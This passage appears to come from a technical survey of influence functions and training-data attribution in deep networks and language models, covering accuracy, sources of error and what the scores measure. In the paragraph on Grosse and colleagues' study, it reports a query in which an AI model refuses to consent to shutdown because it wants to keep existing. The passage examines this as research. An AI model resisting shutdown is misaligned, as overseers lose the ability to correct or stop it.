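For a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, the full gradients would take up 2 terabytes. With $k=1{,}000$ they take up 200 megabytes, and the matrix to invert has only a million entries. On an image classifier for CIFAR-10 and a language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Earlier versions of influence functions did much worse on both. Averaging over several networks helps TRAK predict the results of retraining from scratch, but the scores then describe what a training procedure tends to produce more than they describe one particular network.

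If the projection is too small, it can change which training example ranks as most influential. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that agreement on which example had the greatest positive influence fell from 68% with $k=1{,}350$ to 44% with 900 and 26% with 450. Treating the model as linear had a smaller effect, with lists of the most influential examples still overlapping by about 75% to 80%. When many examples have similar scores, a small random error can change which one ranks first.

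In large models, the random matrix itself becomes a problem, because reducing one layer's million-entry gradient to 1,024 numbers takes a matrix with about a billion entries. Kachler, Sileo and Denis explain in *Influcoder* (2026) that two methods from 2025, LoGra and TrackStar, avoid this by projecting the layer's gradient matrix from both sides. Since the gradient is built from products $sa^T$, one can shorten $a$ and $s$ to 32 numbers each and multiply the results to get a 32 by 32 matrix. The two projections together need only 64,000 entries. LoGra does this by adding small extra layers to the network, which keeps memory use low.

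TrackStar estimates curvature from the average products of the compressed gradients, using both the training data and the queries. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this takes one pass over the training gradients. They then scale the gradients to length 1 so that a few very large ones don't dominate every ranking. The compressed gradients can stay on disk for later queries, but they still take up a lot of space when the training set is large.

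### Differentiating through the training run

All the methods that use curvature at the final parameters inherit the assumption that training ended near a minimum. Unrolling avoids this assumption by following the effect of an example through the actual steps of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the basic formula for leaving an example out of the single step $t^*$:

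$$\Delta L(q)\approx\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^T\Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*}).$$

The last gradient gives the missing update to the parameters. Each later step multiplies the remaining effect by $I-\eta_tH_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the curvature. With one parameter, a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step leaves 90% of the effect, so 35% is left after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. With a curvature of 0.01 instead, 99% is left after ten steps.

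The formula connects gradient products with influence functions. If training uses an example with gradient $g$ at each of $K$ steps and the curvature stays constant, the effects on the parameters add up to

$$\big[I-(I-\eta H)^K\big]H^{-1}g .$$

For $K=1$ this is $\eta g$, which TracIn uses. As $K$ grows, it approaches $H^{-1}g$, which appears in the influence formula. With $g=1$, a step size of 0.1 and ten steps, the effect is 0.65 for a curvature of 1, not far from the value of 1 that the influence formula gives. For a curvature of 0.01, the effect is about 1, while the influence formula gives 100. Influence functions can therefore greatly overstate an example's effect in flat directions if training took too few steps to move far along them.

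SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to real training runs. It divides the run into a few segments and uses saved checkpoints to estimate an average gradient and an EK-FAC curvature for each. It applies the constant-curvature formula within each segment, then carries the effects of earlier segments through the later ones. This takes roughly as much computation as one EK-FAC calculation per segment, plus storage for the checkpoints.

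MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), differentiates through all the steps without this averaging. It treats the training run as one computation whose inputs include the weight of every training example, and backpropagates from the query's loss at the end of training to those weights. To do this, it has to store or recompute the model's state at every step. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all training examples, but each query needs its own pass through the run. Sindlinger and colleagues expected both methods to match leave-one-out retraining more closely than K-FAC does, but left them out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries.

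Deng and colleagues looked for the sources of error in unrolling. They left an example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged and compared the result with unrolling's prediction. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with the AdamW optimizer, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Removing an example therefore changes this divisor as well as the gradient. If all the gradients double, for instance, the steps of plain gradient descent also double, while AdamW's soon return to about their previous size. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes the change in the divisor and measured how well each formula ranked the examples.

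| Model | Learning rate | Rank correlation, plain formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The corrected formula did better every time, but at the highest learning rate the convolutional network's correlation was still only 0.090. In a closer study of a small MNIST network, almost all the remaining error came from using a first-order approximation for the change in the parameters. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps are less like infinitesimal changes. It also grows with the number of steps left in the run, because the errors accumulate. Rounding and other hardware effects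 were minor.

Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each example that needs no retraining and had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors. For choosing training data, they recommend predicting effects only a few steps ahead, which often worked at least as well as predicting to the end of the run. This advice doesn't help explain an existing model, because its learning rate and training length are already fixed.

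### Predicting influence rankings with a small encoder

Kachler and colleagues avoid computing most of the gradients by training a small text encoder to imitate the influence rankings of a larger language model. Their method, Influcoder, first computes gradients for a sample of training texts and queries, using only the parameters of a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning. It then projects these gradients and takes the cosine for each pair. The encoder learns to turn each text into a short list of numbers, its embedding, so that the cosines between embeddings match the cosines between gradients. After that, scoring a new training text takes one pass through the encoder.

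With a 68-million-parameter encoder and the language model Qwen3-4B, this method was 35 times as fast as LoGra. Each embedding has 512 numbers, regardless of the size of the language model. The time saved made up for the set-up time after about 25,000 texts, even compared with running LoGra on a smaller model from the same family.

The researchers also tested how well several methods could find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 texts, with the language model Pythia-1B as the target. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Influcoder scored 0.646 in 373 seconds, including set-up, and LESS, which uses LoRA gradients directly, scored 0.659 in about 4,800 seconds. The same encoder without this training scored 0.544, so general similarity between texts accounts for much of the result.

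Influcoder did much worse on kinds of text that it hadn't seen in training. It also learns from gradient cosines, which leave out curvature, so even a perfect imitation would repeat their errors in predicting the effects of retraining. AirRep, a similar method, trains its encoder on losses measured in thousands of small training runs. Its training signal therefore comes from actual retraining, but those runs require compute before the encoder can be trained.

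## What an influence score measures in a deep network

According to the usual argument, influence functions explain a prediction because they predict the result of leave-one-out retraining. If the prediction would have been different without a certain training example, that example is part of the reason for it. The argument assumes four things:

1. The training loss has a single minimum, so there is one definite model that training without the example would produce.
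2. Training has reached that minimum.
3. Removing one example is a small enough change for a derivative to predict.
4. The effect of retraining is stable, so a second attempt would give the same answer.

A deep network usually meets neither of the first two conditions.

When the training loss has more than one minimum, the effect of removing an example can depend on where retraining starts. Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and learns from two examples, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), that both have the target 1. Training gives the parameters (1, 0), which fit both examples exactly. Without the second example, any parameters that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If we retrain from the parameters (1, 0), they don't change and the model still predicts 1 for the removed example, but if we retrain from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5) and that prediction falls to 0.5.

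When a model fits a training example exactly, the loss on that example has zero gradient, so the influence function predicts that removing the example would change nothing. This holds if retraining starts from the trained parameters, but not if it starts from scratch.

### Accuracy in larger networks

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from one small convolutional network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, 2020) tested whether influence estimates would be as accurate in other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, and used networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. After training a network, they removed one flower at a time from the training set, continued training from the existing parameters, and compared the change in a test flower's loss with the influence estimate.

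For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, making the loss more like a bowl with one lowest point. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Estimates with an approximate inverse Hessian were only slightly worse than those with the exact one, so the approximation wasn't the main source of error.

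Basu and colleagues then tested larger networks. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and removed the 40 training images with the most influence on it, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations between the estimated and measured effects of each removal.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
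|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, influence scores become less accurate as networks get deeper. Weight decay doesn't always help, and the scores were more accurate without it for three of the five networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also depends on the test image. In the small convolutional network, the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues removed low-scoring training images instead of the highest-scoring ones.

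On ImageNet, influence scores for two random test photographs had correlations below 0.15 with the effects measured by retraining. But the retraining was itself an unreliable standard. After each deletion, the model was trained for two more epochs. Two more epochs without any deletion lowered the loss on one test photograph by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Deleting one of 1.2 million training photographs is unlikely to have an effect that stands out against changes of this size.

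Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, dispute the finding on network size. They repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth, though their procedure differed somewhat because they removed the flowers with the highest loss and retrained only the last layer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, their correlations fell sharply as the networks grew, so their reply weakens the evidence from Iris more than the evidence from larger networks.

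Epifano and colleagues also criticise the measurements, because rank correlation ignores the size and sign of the effects. If the estimates for four examples are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the true effects are 1, −1, −2 and −3, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although three of the four estimates have the wrong sign. In one comparison, two networks both had a correlation of about 0.85, but the estimates followed the true effects closely in only one of them.

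They also object to retraining from the existing parameters. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly for the Iris network but made sudden jumps for an MNIST network. The jumps suggest that the MNIST network had left its old minimum, and an influence function describes only the neighbourhood of that minimum.

Epifano and colleagues conclude that the flawed tests are not evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. But the same flaws undermine favourable results, including a high rank correlation.

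### Five sources of the gap

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts by changing one thing at a time.

The analysis starts with retraining the network from its original random weights with one example left out. Retraining from the trained parameters instead can give a different result, and this difference is the warm-start gap, which also appears in the model with two parameters.

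The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian has the same effect as adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters. The damped formula therefore describes a network whose loss penalizes moving away from $\theta^s$.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because further training would change the network even with no example removed. Suppose we are estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, but stop training when the estimate is 3. If we then delete the 10 and train to the end, the estimate moves to 2.5, a shift of −0.5. Finishing the training accounts for +1 of this shift and the deletion for −1.5. Bae and colleagues regard the shift from further training as a nuisance, since the user wants to know only the effect of the deletion.

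The last two parts are linearisation error, from using a derivative for a finite change, and solver error, from approximating the inverse Hessian.

For each of several models, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples from the training data, one at a time. They measured each part of the gap by the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data.

| Part of the gap | Fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Small transformer, news text |
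|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Proximity | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
| Linearisation | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
| Solver | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression, all five parts were zero to three decimal places. In the neural networks, nearly all of the gap came from the first three parts, so better algorithms for inverting the Hessian would have brought the estimates little closer to the results of retraining. The large warm-start gap conflicts with a check by Basu and colleagues, who found little difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters.

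In further tests on a fully connected network, more weight decay reduced every part of the gap, and longer training reduced the non-convergence part. More damping made the linear approximation and the solver more accurate but widened the proximity gap. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found.

### The question that influence functions answer

If most of the gap doesn't come from errors in the calculation, the calculation must be a good answer to some other question. Bae and colleagues define that question as a training problem, whose solution they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the deletion of an example $z$ from $n$ training examples, it is

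$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(x_i,\theta),\,f(x_i,\theta^s)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 ,$$

where $f(x_i,\theta)$ is the network's output for training input $x_i$. The last term penalises movement away from the trained parameters, and the middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$.

The first term replaces the ordinary training loss with a Bregman divergence. If $L_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the network outputs $y$, and $y^s$ is the trained network's output, then

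$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^T(y-y^s).$$

This term measures how far the loss lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For the usual losses it is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't changed, so the trained network minimises it wherever training stopped. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising it is the same as training on the same inputs with the network's own predictions in place of the labels.

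In the example that stopped at 3, all five labels become 3. With no damping, deleting the 10 means minimising

$$\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2-\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12(10-\theta)^2 ,$$

which gives $\theta=1.25$, a shift of −1.75. The influence function predicts −1.4, because the gradient of the loss on the 10 is −7, the curvature is 1 and the weight is 1/5. The estimate is much closer to the PBRF than to the shift of −0.5 from ordinary retraining.

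*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula with damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation of retraining. The formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes in weight, so the estimate for a deletion still has a linearisation error, here the difference between −1.4 and −1.75.

Bae and colleagues used five kinds of network trained on MNIST to test how closely influence estimates of the change in test loss match the results of retraining and how closely they match the PBRF.

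| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These are rank correlations. Those for retraining may be lower than Basu and colleagues found partly because Bae and colleagues removed random training examples rather than the most influential ones, as Basu and colleagues did. For LeNet, even the rank correlation with the PBRF is only moderate, although the Pearson correlation was 0.93.

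They also tried a more familiar standard. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference to remove the effect of longer training. On four datasets, influence estimates then had Pearson correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single round of retraining. Influence functions therefore provide information about how deleting an example would affect an existing network.

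The PBRF measures how a trained network's answer to the query would change if we made the network do slightly worse on one training example, while changing its parameters and its predictions on the training data as little as possible.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) roughly matches the question of an engineer who wants to know which examples the current network would have to unlearn to change an answer, but not that of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether the bank would have approved her if it had never trained its model on a faulty record. The PBRF keeps the model's predictions for the other training records near their present values, including any predictions that the faulty record helped to shape. Much of what the model learned from that record about other applicants therefore stays in place, and her refusal may depend on it.

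Bae and colleagues argue that uses of influence functions seldom require exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of a small set of MNIST images and ranked all the images by the PBRF's version of self-influence. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top 20% of the ranking. Like TracIn's similar result, this supports using the scores to clean data, but not to explain a particular prediction.

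*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* measures EK-FAC's accuracy by its agreement with the PBRF, so the reported accuracy doesn't show that deleting the highest-ranked text and retraining would change the model's answer.

### Randomness between training runs

Leave-one-out retraining gives a different network each time, because training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. This would be a problem even for an influence score that predicted retraining perfectly. *f-INE* (2025) shows that this randomness alone makes the loss on the same test example vary significantly between runs. The influence scores vary too, so a training example that looks unimportant in one run may matter in the next.

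Suppose the loss at a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting one example raises the average loss by 0.005. Measuring this increase with a standard error of 0.0025 would take 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it. If we pair the runs, using the same starting weights and data order in each pair, much of the noise cancels. If the two losses in a pair have a correlation of 0.99, 32 pairs are enough.

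*LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on 1,024 passages of text. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with a different passage left out of each, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, they kept the starting weights and data order the same, and removed the omitted passage from its batch without moving any other passage. Running this many trainings is feasible only for a small training set.

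*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes training noise from noise in the attribution method, which may use random projections or depend on one particular trained model. Researchers commonly average over several runs to reduce both. Because all queries share each training run, their errors are correlated, so testing more queries reduces the noise more slowly than independent measurements would.

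In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead study how the dataset affects the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. An example can greatly affect this distribution without changing its average. Suppose that with a certain example in the data, half the runs output a probability of 0.1 for a query and half output 0.9. Without the example, every run outputs 0.5. The average is 0.5 either way, so a score based on averages would be zero, even though removing the example would change the output in every run.

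Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions arise as a limit of unrolling the training run, even if the loss isn't convex. This justifies the formula for deep networks better than the classical derivation does, but only as a statement about many possible training runs.

*f-INE* measures a training example's influence by how easily someone could tell models trained with it from models trained without it. In the numerical case above, if the losses are normally distributed, someone who saw one model's loss at the query could guess with about 51% accuracy whether that model was trained with the example, so the example has almost no influence by this measure.

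Bayesian methods also work with a distribution of models, defined by a probability distribution over the parameters given the data. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) applies this view to attribution. Epifano and colleagues trained Bayesian versions of their networks and got more accurate influence estimates on Iris in almost all cases. They attribute this to averaging and stronger regularisation. The advantage disappeared for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

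These stable targets, like TRAK's averages over several networks, describe a training procedure, but the bank used one particular model to refuse the loan. If half of the models trained on the same data with different random seeds would have approved it, the refusal is partly due to the seed, and no training record explains that part.

### Groups of examples

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from noise. Basu and colleagues therefore suggest using groups to get reliable measurements on ImageNet. *dattri* (2024) reports a consistent result using the LDS, which tests predictions about large subsets of the training data. Attribution methods' scores varied little across random seeds, except for methods that performed very poorly.

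The difficulty is that removing a large group is too big a change for a derivative, as with the hundred copies of the number 10. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, two identical examples that are best fitted by $w=1$, and a small penalty that pulls $w$ towards zero:

$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12(w-1)^2+0.05\,w^2 .$$

The minimum is at $w=0.952$. Deleting one example lowers $w$ by only 0.043, because the other example keeps it close to its original value. Deleting both lowers $w$ by 0.952, to zero. The influence function predicts a fall of 0.023 for each example and 0.045 for both, and the prediction for both is 21 times too small.

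The factor of 21 comes from the curvature. The two examples supply 2 of the 2.1 units, so only 0.1 remains after the deletion, but the formula still divides by 2.1. For any quadratic loss, removing a group with total gradient $g_G$ and total curvature $H_G$ shifts the parameters by

$$(H-H_G)^{-1}g_G ,$$

where $H$ is the total curvature of the full loss. Adding up the influence scores gives $H^{-1}g_G$ instead. The sum therefore underestimates the shift, and it does so most severely when the group contains nearly all the examples that determine some combination of parameters. In the hospital data, the records of children are such a group for the feature that marks a patient as a child.

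The estimates can still be in the right order. If every group makes up a fifth of the data and supplies a fifth of the curvature in every direction, each true shift is 1.25 times the estimated one, so the estimates are perfectly correlated with the true shifts. This may help explain why, according to Basu and colleagues, earlier work by Koh and others (2019) supports using influence functions for groups when the loss is convex. The correlation weakens when groups of the same size supply different amounts of the curvature.

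Bae and colleagues found that, in deep networks, the linearisation error increased sharply and the warm-start gap widened as they removed more examples. One response is to add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Epifano and colleagues describe earlier results with this correction as promising, but it takes more computation, and the user still has to decide which groups to test.

Even accurate influence scores for single documents can mislead as an explanation. If a hundred documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing, as Pruthi and colleagues pointed out about duplicates, so the scores would make it seem that none of them mattered.

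### Why unusual examples top the lists

Outliers and mislabelled examples have long gradients, so they can get large scores for many unrelated queries. In logistic regression, if the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.98 for an outlier and 0.02 for an ordinary example, the outlier's gradient is 49 times as long, provided their inputs have the same norm.

When we estimated the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the score for a training number $z$ and a query $q$ was $-(\theta-q)(\theta-z)$. The factor $\theta-z$ is the same for every query, and it is largest in magnitude for the 10. The 10 therefore has the most influence on every query except $q=\theta$, where all the scores are zero. The scores correctly describe the effect of slightly changing a training number's weight, but we learn more from them about the 10 than about any particular prediction.

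RelatIF, which Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite proposed in 2020, ranks examples by their influence relative to their effect on the whole model. One version divides the score by the size of the shift in the parameters:

$$\frac{\mathcal I(z,q)}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\|}.$$

Suppose extra weight on an outlier shifts two parameters at a rate of (3, 4), while extra weight on an ordinary example shifts them at a rate of (1, 0). If the query's loss depends only on the first parameter, with a slope of 1, the influence scores are 3 and 1. Dividing by the lengths of the shifts, 5 and 1, gives relative scores of 0.6 and 1. The ordinary example now ranks first because it shifts only the parameter that affects the query's loss.

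This makes the list more specific to the query, but it also changes what the score measures. If a mislabelled record caused hundreds of wrong predictions, including this one, RelatIF may move it down the list, even though someone trying to repair the model would want it at the top. Scaling all gradients to length 1, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, involves a similar choice.

These choices can greatly change the ranking. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models. Four used gradients, either raw, scaled to length 1, adjusted for the optimiser or multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Within each family of methods, the full rankings agreed only moderately. Gradient methods agreed little with methods based on the model's internal states or on word overlap between texts.

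A person who controls the query can also manipulate its scores. Ghorbani and colleagues point out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that the influence formula depends on the query only through its gradient. A small change $\delta$ to a query image changes this gradient by about $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L\cdot\delta$, which can be enough to alter the scores. They calculate that, for a simple network, this fragility increases with the number of input features, so images are especially vulnerable because they have thousands of pixels.

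## What influence functions find in language models

A language model's answer may repeat a passage from its training text or combine what the model learned from thousands of passages. The answer alone is usually not enough to tell which. Influence functions can help, because a copied answer should depend heavily on a few documents with nearly the same wording, while a combined one should depend slightly on many.

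### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues made the first large study of this kind in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous largest had 300 million. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and they searched for training passages that made the completion more probable. A high score means that a passage is helpful, as in most work on language models.

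The keyword filter that they sometimes used to narrow the search was a version of BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents in a search engine. Each word $t$ gets the weight

$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{C-c_t+0.5}{c_t+0.5}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of documents and $c_t$ the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of 4.6, and one that occurs in 900 has a weight of 0.1. In this version, a document's score is the total weight of the words it shares with the query. Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter biases the results. If two queries have different lists of influential passages, the keyword step may be the reason. For other searches, they therefore used an unfiltered sample of the training text.

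In one query, someone asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it declines because it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies and another about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The second described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the query but had a common theme of wanting to go on living or operating.

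Grosse and colleagues found the same shift towards abstract connections for queries about programming and mathematics, and for queries whose influential passages were in another language. Within a model, the middle layers accounted for the most abstract connections, while the layers near the input and output responded more to particular words. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorising a few of them. For conversations like the one about shutdown, they concluded that the model was imitating similar behaviour in its training text rather than planning.

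That conclusion relies partly on people recognising a theme in the top passages. The theme makes the list plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but doesn't show that it is faithful. The assistant in the shutdown query had also been fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of good responses, but the calculation covered only the model before fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some passages with even more influence.

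Influence fell to nearly zero when a passage mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order, which didn't fit the picture of abstract understanding. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", a passage has much influence only if the description comes before the name, though a person searching the training text for the source of the answer would accept either order. The order probably matters because these models learn to predict each word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with "George Washington" trains the model to predict the description from the name, which is a different task.

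### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same technique to compare how models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million training documents, each 512 tokens (words or parts of words) long. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which the model worked through step by step. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation, and each model was given two of these three kinds, both of which it could solve reliably. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model would get half of them wrong.

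Completions vary in length and predictability, so Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the completion's information content, which is its negative log-probability under the model. If a document raises the log-probability of two completions by 0.1 each, and their information contents are 2 and 20, the adjusted scores are 0.05 and 0.005.

For factual questions, a document's influence on one answer was a poor predictor of its influence on another. For reasoning questions of the same type, a document's influence scores were strongly correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with other slope problems with different numbers. After the adjustment for information content, individual documents also usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones.

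They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. For most slope questions, the top 100 or so documents included a procedure for calculating a slope, in a formula or in code. Code was much more common at the top and bottom of the rankings than in the training data as a whole, so some of it helped and some of it hurt.

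Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers. The missing answers are good evidence against simple retrieval. The correlations are harder to interpret, since solutions to slope problems share wording and layout as well as a method. A document might help with all of them because it has the same step-by-step format.

The study also checked its influence scores against retraining, though on a smaller scale. Removing influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and retraining it lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random documents or those with the most similar gradients. This supports using the method on fine-tuning data, but the study could not repeat the test on the 5 million documents behind its main findings.

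### Why keyword search can do better

BM25 never uses the model, so it would return the same documents for a trained network and a random one. It therefore fails the basic test that Adebayo and colleagues set for saliency maps. It is still hard to beat at finding text that states a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found BM25 better than TracIn at tracing new facts they had taught a model. Sindlinger and colleagues also report that Chang and colleagues (2025) found their own method, TrackStar, worse than BM25 at retrieving text from which a fact follows.

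Text that states a fact may differ from text that affects the model's answer for several reasons. The model may already have learned the fact. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 after "The capital of France is", the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for "Paris" is only −0.02, so training on this sentence barely changes the parameters through that logit. In a sentence about a hotel where the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10, the derivative is 45 times as large. Many documents may also state the same fact, so that none of them matters much alone. A statement may also have no effect if its words are in the wrong order.

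Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that attribution tests can count a training example as relevant because it entails the fact being tested or because training on it changes the model, and these two standards may conflict. If a highly influential passage doesn't state the fact, nobody can tell whether the passage is meaningful or noise, because there is no good enough theory of how models learn facts.

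In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found that TrackStar did worse than other methods when the test was the effect on the model, where influence methods should do best if the standards differ in this way. They trained two GPT-2-type models, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts from Project Gutenberg, and had them generate sentences. For each sentence, they trained the model for one more step on the training texts that a method ranked highest and measured how much the sentence's probability changed, up or down.

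| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia, top text | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top text | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.6% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar, simplified | 3.9% | 8.9% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 57.0% | 75.7% | 103.0% |
| The paper's own method | 133.8% | 77.7% | 98.3% | 355.1% |

On Wikipedia, the texts TrackStar chose had little more effect than randomly chosen ones. Berdoz and colleagues used a version without its adjustment for the query, which may have weakened it. TrackStar also scales gradients to length 1 when it ranks texts, although a training step changes the model more when a text's gradient is longer. It may therefore score lower on this test because it ignores length. The measure also ignores direction, so a text that made the sentence less likely counts as much as one that made it more likely.

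Their own method turns the calculation round. It takes ten small training steps on the generated sentence and ten steps in the opposite direction, then records how differently the two resulting models predict each training text. For a tiny step, the difference is proportional to

$$\nabla L(z)^T F^{-1}\,\nabla L(q),$$

where $F$ is an estimate of curvature that takes the place of the Hessian. This is the same product as in an influence function, apart from its sign, so the method's success doesn't count against the idea of influence. It does suggest that a poor result for one algorithm shouldn't be taken as a verdict on all of them.

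### Removing a property and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier studies of language models never checked whether influential text had the property that mattered. A passage may score highly because it shares some other feature with the query. They therefore designed an experiment in which they knew where an ability came from:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and remove every training sentence that contains it.
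2. Train one model on the full text and another on what remains.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since these depend on the removed text.
4. Calculate influence for the first model and see whether the removed sentences come out on top.

The models were of the GPT-2 type and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. Besides reflexive pronouns, the tests covered "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars"; negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that need a negation; and wh-island effects, which concern how questions are formed.

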